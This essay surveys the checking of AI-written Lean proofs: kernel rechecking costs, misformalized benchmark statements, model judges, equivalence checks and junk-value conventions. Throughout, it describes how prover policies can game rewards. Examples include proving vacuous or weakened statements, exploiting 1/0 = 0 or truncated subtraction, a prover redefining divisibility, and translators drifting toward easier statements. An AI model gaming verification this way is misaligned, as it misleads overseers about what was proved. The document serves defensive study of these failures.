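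Lean's developers fixed the memory problem within about three hours and the remaining mismatch five days later. The kernel had worked correctly throughout, and `#print axioms` showed the extra axiom by name.

Con-leche also needs a working compiler, but it is one fixed program that an attacker can't rewrite. With `native_decide`, whoever writes the proof chooses which program to compile, so a policy could search all of Lean's library for a function whose compiled version disagrees with its definition. This is a strong reason for trainers to reject the extra axiom. The Riemann proof shows that very large projects can manage without that axiom. The proof relies on only the three standard axioms and leaves even long calculations to the kernel.

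### Rechecking proofs of millions of lines

The Riemann proof was the first big test of the new kernels. Alpöge released its 17 million lines on 20 November 2026, and *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, certified it the next day. The communities worked through the four questions that Xena had proposed eight days earlier for AI-written proofs: whether the statement is right, whether the code compiles, whether the code proves that statement, and whether the proof is valid.

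Dozens of people compiled the library and obtained the same exported file. Comparator and a similar mode of con-leche confirmed that the theorem matched a separate copy of the statement that used only Mathlib. Several kernels then accepted the proof, including the official one, con-leche, con-ron and others written in different programming languages. The kernels worked from the exported file, which contains only data, so malicious code in the source could not interfere.

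Sutherland records that the versions of the new kernels con-leche and con-ron included with the latest Lean release declined to check the proof because it contained one inductive type that they didn't support. A newer version of con-leche handled it. Declining does not indicate whether a proof is valid, and the Kernel Arena does not count it as a mistake. In training, though, the safe choice is to withhold the reward when a kernel declines, so the policy sometimes gets no reward for a correct proof.

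Sutherland's timings give a rough idea of how much computation repeated checking would take in training. Con-leche took about 3.5 thread-hours to check the Riemann proof, or 8.5 milliseconds of thread time per declaration. Nanoda took about 37 thread-hours, roughly ten times as many. Both figures are upper limits on the work done, since some threads may have been idle at times.

Suppose a batch has 1,024 submissions, the number Leanabell-Prover used, and an ordinary submission adds 20 declarations to Mathlib. According to the Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "mathlib"*, con-leche took 17 minutes to check all of Mathlib.

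| What the trainer checks for each of 1,024 submissions | Estimated computing time |
|---|---|
| 20 new declarations, con-leche | 3 thread-minutes |
| All of Mathlib again, con-leche | 290 machine-hours |
| A proof as large as the Riemann proof, con-leche | 3,550 thread-hours |
| A proof as large as the Riemann proof, nanoda | 37,800 thread-hours |

For ordinary problems, checking time depends almost entirely on whether the trainer rechecks Mathlib every time. Checking it once is enough if the trainer confirms that each submission uses the same copy. Sutherland did this for the Riemann proof by comparing 8,322 Mathlib files, byte for byte, with the official copies. The first row leaves out the time to start the checker and load Mathlib, which would probably take longer than checking 20 declarations.

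Even the enormous proofs are affordable to check. At an assumed five cents per thread-hour, checking a batch of 1,024 would cost about $180 with con-leche and $1,900 with nanoda. Writing the proofs would cost far more, given that Anthropic's AI needed 11 days to produce its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The trainer could also save money by sending the other kernels only the proofs that compile.

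Time and memory are harder to manage. One machine with 64 threads would need about 55 hours to check the batch with con-leche, and each check takes about 50 gigabytes of memory. Developments are also growing quickly. De Moura mentions one with more than 50 million lines and proposals for libraries of over a billion, and says the current way of running external kernels won't scale that far. He wants more compact export files and kernels that can check a development in stages, so that a small change doesn't require rechecking everything.

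## Audits of formal benchmarks: proving the wrong theorem

A kernel with no bugs would still accept a proof of the wrong theorem. If the trainer's formal statement differs from the original problem, the policy can earn its reward with a valid proof that uses only the standard axioms, without solving the problem. Comparator and SafeVerify don't detect this mismatch because both treat the trainer's statement as correct. Auditors have found incorrect formal statements in most of the well-known collections, including some that experts had already reviewed.

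### Three wrong versions of Fermat's Last Theorem

The harm a misformalized statement does in training depends on how easily the policy can prove it. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is at least 3. Here are three ways to get it wrong, starting with Buzzard's example:

```
-- false, because 0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3
∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n

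-- too easy: covers only exponents divisible by 4
∀ a b c n : ℕ, a > 0 → b > 0 → c > 0 →
  n ≥ 3 → 4 ∣ n → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n

-- vacuous: no n is both at least 3 and less than 3
∀ a b c n : ℕ, a > 0 → b > 0 → c > 0 →
  n ≥ 3 → n < 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
```

Buzzard's version is false because it allows zeros. A model therefore can't legitimately earn a reward on it unless the system also trains on disproofs, as AlphaProof does.

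The version of Fermat's Last Theorem with only exponents divisible by 4 is true. Fermat proved it for exponent 4, and the other cases follow because a⁴ᵏ is the fourth power of aᵏ. A policy that proves this version gets the same reward as it would for the full theorem, which took mathematicians more than 350 years to prove.

The vacuous version has contradictory hypotheses, so its proof would work just as well if the conclusion were 2 + 2 = 5.

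Real examples are harder to spot. Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe a problem from CombiBench, a combinatorics benchmark, about the smallest period N of a sequence. An early formal version assumed that the sequence has no period smaller than N. But under the formal definition every sequence has period 0, so the assumption is false whenever N is positive. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) reports a similar mistake in a definition from Google DeepMind's repository of the same name, a collection of research problems in Lean. The definition required a polynomial's coefficient of xⁱ to be odd for every natural number i. But all the coefficients beyond the polynomial's degree are 0, which is even, so no polynomial qualifies. Any theorem that assumed such a polynomial would have been vacuous.

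A statement can also assume its own conclusion. *A Formally Verified Library of Mathematical Finance in Lean 4* (2026) lists 20 of its results as narrower than the textbook claims. In 11 of them, the definition of the input already requires the conclusion, so the proof only has to restate it. Junk values such as 1/0 = 0 make many more statements easier to prove than they look.

### Where the mistakes come from

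*Formal Conjectures* sorts 291 corrected misformalizations by cause:

| Cause | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Mistranslating the text | 140 | leaving out a hypothesis that the text states |
| Misunderstanding what a Lean expression means | 103 | forgetting that the natural numbers include 0 |
| Unstated convention in the source | 23 | a question meant only for sufficiently large N |
| Source misreports the original problem | 15 | "chromatic number ℵ₀" instead of "at most ℵ₀" |
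| Misreading Lean's syntax | 9 | a misplaced parenthesis |
| Mathematical error in the source | 1 | Erdős Problem 728 |

The formalizer was therefore responsible for 252 of the 291. In the other 39, a literal translation would still have been wrong, so comparing the Lean statement with the source text would not have been enough to find the error.

Browning and colleagues count more corrections in the same repository, with 511 merged for 3,604 formal statements as of 2 October 2026. The repository's own paper counts 7,559 statements, but this includes 2,752 small lemmas that test or support definitions. The correction counts may differ because one misformalization sometimes takes several corrections to fix.

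Neither count measures the share of statements that are still wrong. DeepMind's audit of a fixed set of 100 statements from the repository is a better guide. It found at least 14 unfaithful statements, of which seven had minor changes that left the problem at least as hard, four were unprovable, and three were weaker than intended. Only the last three could have given a prover credit for proving too little. That is reassuring, but 43 of the 100 were test or support lemmas, which are presumably easier to state correctly than research problems.

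### miniF2F, five benchmarks and the *Annals*

The errors in miniF2F, the benchmark used to test most provers, had a much larger effect. In *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025) compared the formal and informal versions of all 488 problems and found discrepancies in more than half. They corrected over 300 Lean statements, 16 of which had been unprovable. Many of the others were too easy. Some covered only non-negative numbers when the original problem covered all real numbers, some added a helpful assumption, and some included the answer that contestants have to find.

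They then tested provers under competition conditions. A translation model translated the informal problems into Lean statements, human experts picked out faithful translations, and a prover tried to prove them. A proof did not count as a solution if its statement excessively simplified the competition problem. The table shows the results on the 244 test problems with Kimina's translator, for the original benchmark and the milder of two corrected versions.

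| Prover | Accepted by Lean, original | Solved, original | Accepted by Lean, corrected | Solved, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimina-Prover-Distill-7B | 60.2% | 35.2% | 62.3% | 58.6% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | 69.7% | 40.2% | 63.5% | 60.2% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 | 77.5% | 49.2% | 74.2% | 69.7% |

Around four in ten proofs accepted on the original benchmark were valid but proved a much easier problem than the one in the competition, compared with about one in eighteen on the corrected version.

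Ammanamanchi and colleagues wrote programs that search Lean statements for risky patterns, such as division with no guarantee that the denominator is nonzero. The programs then try to prove that the problem can't arise, and report the statement if they fail. Across 13 versions of five benchmarks, with 10,318 problems including duplicates, this produced 4,833 warnings. Many are harmless, but 398 come with a certificate that Lean can check, such as a counterexample or a proof that the hypotheses contradict each other. Half of the 398 are axioms in ProverBench, a benchmark that DeepSeek released with its prover. A prover can cite such an axiom as the proof if it is left in place.

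Faulty statements can also make a prover look worse than it is. The same team corrected 20 unprovable problems by hand. DeepSeek's 7B model and an 8B version of Kimina-Prover had solved none of the originals, but they solved three and two of the corrected versions, respectively.

AnnalsChallenge, a set of 50 theorems from the *Annals of Mathematics*, shows that careful experts can miss errors in formal statements. Browning and colleagues wrote the statements by hand over ten months, and mathematicians with Lean experience reviewed each one in depth. The team then had Claude Fable 5, then GPT 5.6 Sol Ultra, then Claude Fable 5 again check for subtle errors, with instructions to test definitions on special cases. The models found nothing significant in 32 statements and mistakes in 11, which the team confirmed and fixed before release.

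For the remaining seven, the slip was in the published paper. One theorem bounds a positive number by a multiple of log ℓ, where ℓ is an unrestricted size. If ℓ is 1, the logarithm is 0 and the bound fails, so the theorem must assume that ℓ is at least 2. An expert supplies that assumption without noticing, but a Lean statement has to include it explicitly.

### Why rewarded proofs contain more errors than the statements

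Suppose that 10% of a trainer's statements are wrong. Suppose also that the policy proves 60% of the wrong ones, because many are too easy, and only 20% of the right ones. Out of 100 statements:

| | Wrong statements | Right statements |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 10 | 90 |
| Share proved | 60% | 20% |
| Rewarded proofs | 6 | 18 |

Six of the 24 rewarded proofs, or 25%, are for wrong statements. In terms of odds:

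odds of a wrong statement after a proof = odds before × (chance of proving a wrong statement / chance of proving a right one)

Here the odds that a statement is wrong start at 1 to 9. Multiplying by the ratio of 3 gives odds of 1 to 3 among rewarded proofs, so 25% of them are for wrong statements. The effect is worse on harder problems. If the policy could prove only 5% of the right statements, 57% of its rewarded proofs would be for wrong ones. If it could prove 90% of them, the figure would be 7%, which is below the initial 10% share of wrong statements.

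The training method also matters, because GRPO dampens the effect of easy statements. If expert iteration keeps one proof per statement, a quarter of its new examples come from wrong statements. Under GRPO, each pass has an advantage of √((1 − s)/s) at a pass rate of s, so the average upward push per attempt is s times that, or √(s(1 − s)), which is 0.49 at a pass rate of 60% and 0.40 at 20%. If 10 of every 100 statements were wrong, and every wrong statement had a pass rate of 60% and every right one 20%, wrong statements would account for 12% of the total upward push.

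The damage is greatest when someone takes these proofs as solutions to the original problems, or uses them to decide which translations to keep.

*FormalEvolve* (Lu, Wang and Liu, 2026) describes a system that writes many Lean versions of each problem and keeps the ones that a model judge considers faithful. A prover then makes 64 attempts per problem, spread over those versions. People checked samples from this system and from simpler ones. They found severe errors in 10 of 150 statements that the judge had approved (7%) and in 33 of 161 statements that the prover had gone on to prove (20%).

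The samples are not quite comparable, because the first came entirely from ProofNet, a benchmark of undergraduate mathematics, while the second also included problems from CombiBench. But the published totals imply that 132 of the 161 proved statements also came from ProofNet, so the difference in subject probably explains only part of the gap. For selection alone to explain the gap, the prover would have to succeed about 3.6 times as often on severely wrong statements as on the rest, which is close to the factor of three assumed above.

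### Trying to disprove the statement

The filter that takes the least effort is to have a prover try to prove the negation of each statement. A disproof shows that a statement is false, and a proof that its hypotheses contradict each other shows that it is vacuous. DeepMind regularly runs AlphaProof on the Formal Conjectures repository to look for proofs and disproofs, and people who inspect the results find that most reveal misformalizations.

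Removing false statements barely reduces the 25%, however, because the policy never earned a reward for them. A filter has to catch the easy theorems, which can't be disproved because they are true. Disproof attempts also miss many false statements. AlphaProof disproved none of the 100 statements in DeepMind's fixed set in ten runs at each of two search budgets, although the later audit judged four of them unprovable.

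A surprisingly easy proof can also be a sign that the formal statement misstates the problem. Ammanamanchi and colleagues cite Erdős Problem 124, where nobody noticed that the formal statement was weaker than Erdős had intended until Aristotle, a prover from the company Harmonic, found a trivial proof. This sign is useful for a famous open problem, where any proof is a surprise, but in training a short proof may only mean that the problem was easy.

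### Model judges

A model judge checks whether a Lean statement matches the original problem. Ospanov and colleagues tested one that first translates the Lean back into English. When the Herald translator made one attempt at each miniF2F test problem, the judge passed 49.6% of the translations and people passed 55.3%, so the judge looked slightly strict. With up to 128 attempts per problem, the judge accepted at least one translation for 97.5% of the problems, but people agreed with it on only 62.7%.

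This can happen even if the judge's error rate stays the same. A judge that occasionally accepts a bad translation will rarely do so in a single attempt, but will often do so at least once in 128 attempts. Reinforcement learning makes far more attempts than that, and it also rewards the ones the judge accepts.

Zhao, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *FYAN*, give the judge less freedom. Their model breaks the original problem into objects, hypotheses and claims, with quotations, before it receives any Lean code. It then pairs these parts with the parts of the Lean statement, and ordinary code computes the verdict from the worst match. If the source assumes x > 0 and x < 1 but the Lean statement assumes only x > 0, then x < 1 has no match and the code counts it as an omission.

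The team that built this audit compared it with a direct judge on 300 statements from the ConsistencyCheck test set, half of which experts had labelled as consistent with their source. By those labels, the structured audit caught 87% of the inconsistent statements and the direct judge 82%, but the audit also rejected 39 consistent statements, against 8 for the direct judge. The team then rechecked every label and decided that 56 of the 150 statements labelled consistent were inconsistent. The published rates imply that the direct judge had been right about all 8 of its apparent false alarms and the structured audit about 29 of its 39. Because the same team set the standard for the new labels, the revised figures may overstate the audit's accuracy.

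### Equivalence with a trusted statement

Where an expert has already formalized a problem, a program can compare a new version with the expert's. Proving that each version implies the other doesn't show that they mean the same thing, because any two provable statements are logically equivalent. Li, Ammanamanchi and colleagues (2026), in *SemantEq*, give the example of "5 is prime" and "√2 is irrational". They also found that a language model asked only for proofs that compile could prove both directions for about two in five pairs of statements with different meanings.

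SemantEq restricts the steps a proof of equivalence can take, whereas an older tool, BEq+, restricts the tactics it can use. Each statement must be derived from the other through logical rearrangement, rewriting with equations and equivalences from the library, changes of variable, and simple weakenings such as dropping part of a conjunction. A program checks that the finished proof term takes only these steps, with a few recorded exceptions, and that it uses the statement it starts from. A stronger prover can then find more valid equivalences without loosening the test.

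The table lists the measured error rates, using the revised labels for the judges. Only rows with the same test set are directly comparable.

| Filter | Test set | Wrong statements caught | Right statements rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct model judge | ConsistencyCheck | 131 of 206 (64%) | 0 of 94 |
| Structured audit | ConsistencyCheck | 160 of 206 (78%) | 10 of 94 (11%) |
| BEq+ | ProofNetVerif | 924 of 934 (99%) | 141 of 369 (38%) |
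| SemantEq, automatic search | ProofNetVerif | 934 of 934 | 127 of 369 (34%) |
| SemantEq, model-written proofs | Li and colleagues' pairs | 104 of 104 | 77 of 407 (19%) |

BEq+ rejected almost all the wrong statements here, but it accepted 54 of the 100 non-equivalent pairs that Li and colleagues assembled as a harder test. SemantEq accepted none of them. SemantEq needs a trusted reference, which is its main weakness. It can help train a translator on problems that people have already formalized, but it can't check translations of new ones. It also accepts any candidate that copies a mistake in the reference.

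If the judges' rates hold in the example with 100 statements, the direct judge would cut the share of rewarded proofs that concern wrong statements from 25% to 11%, and the structured audit would cut it to 8%. This assumes that the judges' mistakes are unrelated to how easy a statement is to prove.

### Human review

Researchers still measure every other filter against human review, but human reviewers miss a lot. Expert reviewers missed errors in 11 of the 50 *Annals* statements, and ConsistencyCheck's experts passed 56 statements that were rejected on a second look.

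Ammanamanchi and colleagues mistakenly report a missing hypothesis in the Lean version of an exercise from a linear algebra textbook. The Lean version doesn't require the vector space V to be finite-dimensional, and they say the theorem fails without this. But the theorem holds for every vector space, so the Lean version is a correct generalization. The exercise asks for a subspace U that meets the null space of a linear map only at zero and has the same image under the map as all of V. Any complement of the null space works, and the axiom of choice, which Lean includes, guarantees that one exists.

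Audits seem to work best when models flag possible errors and people check them. When Ammanamanchi and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to look for six kinds of error in 92 problems, it found 91% of the errors, but only 24% of its flags were correct. A person therefore has to check about four flags to find one real error, which is feasible for a benchmark of 50 theorems but not for 80 million training statements.

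### Models that write their own statements

So far the policy did not influence which statements it was given to prove. If the same model translates a problem and is then rewarded for proving its translation, the easiest way to increase its reward is to write easier statements. This can happen without intent, because some translations will be weaker than others by accident, the weaker ones will be proved more often, and training will make translations like them more common.

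A judge changes this only if it catches enough wrong statements. In the earlier figures, the policy proves 60% of wrong statements and 20% of right ones. Suppose it earns a reward only when the judge approves the statement and Lean accepts the proof. The direct judge misses 36% of wrong statements, so a wrong statement earns a reward 22% of the time, still slightly more often than a right one, at 20%. The structured audit reverses the order, with rewards for 13% of wrong statements and 18% of right ones. But this advantage may not last, because training will favour whatever kinds of error the audit misses. Once the audit misses more than about 30% of the wrong statements the model writes, they again earn rewards more often than right ones. Li and colleagues likewise warn that a translator trained against an evaluator that accepts unfaithful statements learns to write them.

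The results of Lu and colleagues suggest how much a choice of statements can help a prover. On 186 ProofNet problems, their prover solved 34 when it used the benchmark's own statements and between 40 and 46 when it could choose among machine-written versions. They attribute such differences to phrasing, since one faithful version of a theorem can be much harder to prove than another. Phrasing surely explains part of the gap, but if one in five of the proved versions was severely wrong, as in their audit, then only about 36 of FormalEvolve's 45 solutions are acceptable, and most of its lead over the benchmark's statements disappears.

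Some systems don't check faithfulness before they accept a statement. *M2F* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that turned 479 pages of mathematics, mostly textbooks, into 153,853 lines of Lean in about three weeks. While writing the statements, the system keeps an edit only if Lean's feedback shows progress on compilation errors, so an edit that removes an error by weakening the theorem counts as progress. The system does link each statement to its source passage so people can check it later, and it freezes the statements before starting the proofs.

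Freezing the statement stops the prover from changing it, but a translator can still learn which statements lead to proofs. Keeping proof success out of the translator's reward is safer. AlphaProof's translator, for instance, learned from translations that the prover had shown to be equivalent to an expert's version. It is safer still if someone else writes the statement before anyone has a proof. When an AI-discovered counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture appeared in July 2026, the conjecture was already in the Formal Conjectures repository, so the discoverers could not adjust the statement to fit their result.

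### A statement that takes 5,600 lines to define

Software can do most of the checking needed to answer three of Buzzard's four questions about AI-written Lean. The remaining question is whether the statement is right, and someone has to read the statement to answer it. According to Xena, this is usually easy for a mathematician who knows Lean.

The classification of finite simple groups is an exception. Finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, and the theorem is that each one belongs to one of a few infinite families or is one of 26 "sporadic" groups. Axiom Math's statement of the theorem is in Tau Ceti, an AI-generated library, and the file imports more than 250,000 lines from it. The 5,600 lines of definitions that matter to the statement include most of the sporadic groups, which Mathlib doesn't have.

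Buzzard's argument that the proof is the best evidence for the statement works well here. Suppose a typo in the definition of the Monster, the largest sporadic group, makes it describe some other group. The real Monster would then be missing from the list, and the theorem would falsely imply that it doesn't exist. A sound kernel would never accept a proof of a false theorem, so Axiom's proof rules out every error that leaves a real group off the list.

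The same odds formula applies here, with a different ratio. In the training example, wrong statements were three times as likely to be proved as right ones, so a proof raised the probability of an error. Most errors in stating the classification, however, would make the statement false. If a wrong version were only a tenth as likely to have a proof as the right one, a proof would lower a 10% chance of error to about 1%.

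A proof can't rule out errors that make the list too long. If a faulty definition let one of the families include every simple group, the theorem would be trivially true and Lean would accept it. A long proof is some evidence against such an error, because a prover will usually take a shortcut if there is one. The human proof of the classification is more than ten thousand pages long, so a Lean proof of a few hundred lines would have been a clear sign of a mistake.

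Test lemmas can catch some of the remaining errors. Contributors to Formal Conjectures add small proved facts about each new definition, and the repository now has 2,144 of them. For the classification, test lemmas could state how many elements each sporadic group has. Proving them might be difficult for the largest groups, but a mathematician could check the 26 numbers against a published table in a few minutes.

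## Division by zero and other library conventions that make statements easy

Mathematicians leave 1/0 undefined, but in Lean it equals 0. A Lean function must return a value for every input of the right type, so the library has to define a result for division by zero. Lean users call these arbitrary choices junk values. They don't make the logic inconsistent, but they make statements easy to get wrong, because a formula can look the same as in a textbook and mean something else at one input that nobody considered.

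| Expression | Ordinary mathematics | Mathlib |
|---|---|---|
| 1/0 in the real numbers | undefined | 0 |
| 3 − 5 in the natural numbers | no such natural number | 0 |
| 1/2 in the natural numbers | no such natural number | 0 |
| remainder of 7 divided by 0 | undefined | 7 |
| √(−4) in the real numbers | undefined | 0 |
| log(−2) in the real numbers | undefined | log 2 |
| 1 + 1 + 1 + … | diverges | 0 |
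| derivative of the absolute value at 0 | doesn't exist | 0 |

Even people who know Lean well misremember some of these conventions. Ammanamanchi and colleagues list 0 as the logarithm of every negative number, but Mathlib takes the logarithm of the absolute value. Mathlib's standard infinite sum requires a series to converge to the same value in any order. The series 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − … converges to log 2 in a calculus course but fails this requirement, so Mathlib treats it as divergent and gives it the value 0.

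### Why 1/0 = 0 causes no contradiction

In Lean, multiplying both sides of 1/0 = 0 by 0 does not prove 1 = 0, because that step uses the rule (a/b)·b = a, which Lean's library proves only for b ≠ 0. *A Formalization of the Generalized Quantum Stein's Lemma in Lean* (2025) points out that the rule n/n = 1 for natural numbers likewise requires n > 0. Each rule about division must be proved from the definition of division, so the library can include a rule that fails at zero only with a condition that excludes zero.

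Paulson (2021), in *Undefined values, or what do we get when we divide by zero?*, describes the definition as conservative. At worst, the symbol / stands for a slightly different function from the usual one, and that function is well defined by cases. A theorem whose statement doesn't mention division keeps its ordinary meaning, even if its proof uses division throughout. Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, is unaffected because its statement needs only addition, powers and ≠.

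The usual reference is Kevin Buzzard's *Division by zero in type theory: a FAQ* (2020). Wayne defends the same convention in *divide by zero* and refers readers to Buzzard for the reasons so many proof assistants adopt it. He also warns that a convention that suits a theorem prover may not suit a programming language. That seems right, since a program that continues with 0 after a failed division hides a bug.

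The convention makes proofs shorter. In a 2023 discussion among Lean users, Buzzard gave (a + b)/c = a/c + b/c as the canonical example. It holds for every c, because both sides are 0 when c is 0, so users can split a fraction without first proving that the denominator is nonzero. Sébastien Gouëzel's example was the change-of-variables formula for integrals. Mathlib's version doesn't require the function to be integrable, because if it isn't, both sides have the same junk value.

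### What Isabelle and other systems do

Isabelle/HOL, the most widely used form of Isabelle, also sets x/0 = 0. Paulson recalled on the Isabelle mailing list that he arrived at n/0 = 0 while developing arithmetic for Isabelle's first logic, and that others later noticed how convenient it was.

Isabelle instead defines limits through a relation, "the sequence converges to a". The limit is whatever value satisfies the relation, or some unknown value if none does. In Lean, a divergent sum equals 0, so a policy can prove that it is less than 1. If the value is unknown, the policy can neither prove nor disprove such a claim, so it cannot exploit the convention for reward. Some statements are still trivial to prove, because two impossible descriptions get the same unknown value. In Paulson's example, the natural number less than 0 equals the smallest even prime greater than 2.

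Other proof assistants don't let people write 1/0. Agda requires a proof that the denominator is nonzero, though it tries to find one itself, according to a message in *Adventures in Formalization 4* (2015), a thread on the Foundations of Mathematics (FOM) mailing list. PVS has a type of nonzero real numbers, and whenever someone divides, it generates a side condition to prove.

Early versions of Lean also required a proof that the divisor was nonzero, which made rewriting expressions difficult. Suppose x/y carries a proof that y ≠ 0, and you know that y = z. If you replace y with z, the attached proof is still about y, so it no longer has the right type and the user has to repair it by hand. Lean's library dropped the requirement for this reason.

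A function can also return "no answer" explicitly. Kenny Lau showed Lean users a version of division that does this, and asked them not to put it in Mathlib. Every later calculation would have to handle the possibility of no answer. Yury Kudryashov suggested a separate library on top of Mathlib, in which an equation would mean that if one side is defined, so is the other, and the two agree. Such a library would suit people who write statements for training, because they care more about faithful meaning than convenient proofs.

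Mathlib contributor Bhavik Mehta conceded in December 2025 that the library's division-by-zero convention can lead to reasonable-looking statements that don't mean what they should, but he stressed that it can't make Lean accept an incorrect proof.

### A divergent sum that counts as 0

Problem B3 of the 2017 Putnam competition concerns a power series f(x) = c₀ + c₁x + c₂x² + … in which every coefficient is 0 or 1. The task is to show that if f(2/3) = 3/2, then f(1/2) is irrational.

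PutnamBench's formal version ended with `Irrational (f 1/2)`. Lean applies a function before it divides, so it reads this as f(1)/2. *Maestro* (2026), which describes a prover made of several cooperating AI agents, reports that the system refuted the statement. The disproof is short once you fill in the steps:

1. Some series meets the condition. Go through the powers of 2/3 in order and include each one that still fits under 3/2. This gives 1 + 4/9 + 256/6561 + …, which converges to 3/2.
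2. The series has infinitely many coefficients equal to 1. A finite sum of powers of 2/3 is a fraction whose denominator is a power of 3, and 3/2 can't be written that way.
3. At x = 1, every power of x is 1, so f(1) adds up infinitely many ones. The sum diverges, and Lean gives it the value 0.
4. Half of 0 is 0, which is rational, so the formal theorem is false.

In ordinary mathematics, the argument would end at the third step, because f(1) has no value and it makes no sense to call f(1)/2 rational. The claim "f(1)/2 is rational" can be proved for this series only because the sum diverges.

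Here the missing brackets made a true theorem false. If the competition had instead asked for a proof that f(1/2) is rational, they would have made a hard theorem almost trivial, because f(1) is a whole number if finitely many coefficients are 1, and 0 if infinitely many are.

How much harm the junk value does depends on where it appears. If a formal statement equates an infinite sum with π²/6, the proof has to establish convergence, because Lean defines a divergent sum as 0. An upper bound is riskier. In Lean, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … is provably at most 1, because the sum diverges and therefore equals 0.

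Junk values in a hypothesis tend to make the theorem false. A function whose derivative is 0 everywhere is constant, but in Lean the hypothesis `∀ x, deriv f x = 0` also admits functions that are not differentiable at some or all points. A step function satisfies it without being constant, so the formal theorem is false.

### A Goldbach conjecture that 3 + 3 always satisfies

Goldbach's conjecture says that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. It implies that every even number from 6 up is the sum of two odd primes. Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, built a Lean statement that resembles this claim but replaces the equation with a subtraction whose result must be 0. A theorem of this kind can be written as follows:

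```
theorem goldbach_like (n : ℕ) (he : Even n) (hn : 6 ≤ n) :
    ∃ p q : ℕ, p.Prime ∧ q.Prime ∧ p ≠ 2 ∧ q ≠ 2 ∧
      (p + q) - n = 0 :=        -- looks like p + q = n
  ⟨3, 3, by norm_num, by norm_num, by norm_num, by norm_num, by omega⟩
```

The last line uses 3 and 3 as the two primes for every n. The tactic `norm_num` proves that 3 is a prime other than 2, and `omega`, which handles simple arithmetic, proves that 6 − n = 0.

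| n | 3 + 3 − n in the integers | 3 + 3 − n in the natural numbers | Is 3 + 3 equal to n? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| 8 | −2 | 0 | no |
| 20 | −14 | 0 | no |
| 2,000,000 | −1,999,994 | 0 | no |

In the natural numbers, a − b = 0 means only that a is at most b. The theorem therefore states only that there are two odd primes whose sum is at most n, which is obvious when n is at least 6. Reversing the subtraction to n − (p + q) = 0 wouldn't help, because the primes would then only have to add up to at least n. Requiring both conditions would guarantee that p + q = n.

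Karazoupis submitted his version to the public website for comparator, where all six kernel checks correctly accepted it, since the theorem is true. Numerical evaluations in the same submission showed the mismatch at 20. He also used exact integer arithmetic to check the pair (3, 3) against 999,998 targets and found that it fails for 999,997 of them. The counts are consistent because there are (2,000,000 − 6)/2 + 1 = 999,998 even numbers from 6 to 2,000,000, and 3 + 3 equals only the first.

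He worries that a flaw like this could hide in millions of lines of AI-written Lean. The concern is reasonable for the final statement and the definitions it depends on, but much less so for the rest of the proof, as he partly acknowledges. If an intermediate lemma proves only that p + q is at most n, a later step that needs p + q = n will fail to compile. A reader who carefully checks the final statement and its definitions can ignore truncated subtractions everywhere else.

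### Cases that provers brought to light

Maestro refuted 22 benchmark problems, each with a Lean proof that compiles. Eleven of them came from a collection of conditions for verifying programs. Junk values are only one of the reasons these problems were false as stated. The other Putnam problem it refuted describes a regular pentagon as five points that can be visited in equal steps, a description that also fits an equilateral triangle with two corners counted twice.

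An Erdős problem had a flaw that made it easier. Problem 480 asks whether every infinite sequence of numbers between 0 and 1 has infinitely many pairs m, n for which

|x_{m+n} − x_m| ≤ 1/(√5 · n)

The formal version required m ≠ 0 where it should have required n ≠ 0. If n is 0, the left side is x_m − x_m, which is 0, and the right side is 1/0, which Lean defines as 0. The inequality then holds for every m, which solves the problem as formalized. Ammanamanchi and colleagues report that AI systems exposed the error while Boris Alexeev was using ChatGPT and the prover Aristotle to formalize known solutions to Erdős problems.

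*MechMath* (2026) reports flaws in the formal statements of some ProverBench problems. One problem is about products of six consecutive positive integers, but its formal version allows 0. The paper's system checks proofs in ordinary language before translating them into Lean, and its checker rejected every attempt at this problem. In another problem, division by zero makes the statement false for certain values.

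Truncated subtraction can even reverse a result. A problem in the benchmark FormalMath compares the set M of numbers a² + 1 with the set N of numbers b² − 4b + 5, for positive integers a and b. The first few values are:

| b | b² − 4b + 5, as intended | In Lean's natural numbers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 5 |
| 2 | 1 | 5 |
| 3 | 2 | 5 |
| 4 | 5 | 5 |
| 5 | 10 | 10 |

M is {2, 5, 10, 17, …}. The intended N contains the same elements plus 1, so M is a proper subset of N, as claimed in the problem. In Lean, N is missing both 1 and 2, so N is a proper subset of M and the formal statement is false.

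Most of these documented cases are false statements. This probably reflects how people find mistakes more than how often each kind occurs. Disproving a competition problem reveals a mistake because the problem was supposed to be true. When a junk value makes a problem easy, the mistake is easier to miss because the resulting proof looks like any other success.

### Cheating, or correct work on a bad statement?

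A prover that sets n = 0 in Problem 480 breaks no rules, because it uses the library's real definitions and its theorem is true. LongCat-Flash-Prover, by contrast, changed the question by redefining divisibility in its own submission. Whoever wrote the statement of Problem 480 made the mistake, and a prover that reports the shortcut helps that person. The maintainers of arXivLean, a benchmark of theorems from recent research papers, removed the two problems that Maestro had refuted.

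If the prover is also given Erdős's original problem and presents its proof as a solution to it, however, it makes a claim that the proof doesn't support.

A solver's answer can also determine what the question means. *Formal Conjectures* gives the example 1/2 · 2 = ?, with the answer left blank. Lean uses both sides of the equation to determine the type of its numbers. It therefore accepts either the rational number 1, which the problem's author intended, or the natural number 0, because 1/2 rounds down to 0 in the natural numbers. The repository now prevents this by declaring the answer's type in advance.

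Training does not make these distinctions. If the only successful attempt at a hard problem uses n = 0 to avoid the real mathematics, GRPO reinforces that shortcut as strongly as it can. A policy trained on many such statements will learn to try zeros and divergent sums first, which is useful for auditing statements but bad for a system meant to learn number theory.

### Writing statements that survive the edge cases

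The simplest remedy is to add an explicit hypothesis, such as n ≠ 0 for division by n, or b ≤ a for the subtraction a − b. This works when the source assumes the condition, but not when the solver has to prove it. For example, if a problem asks for the value of an infinite sum, a hypothesis that the sum converges removes part of the required proof.

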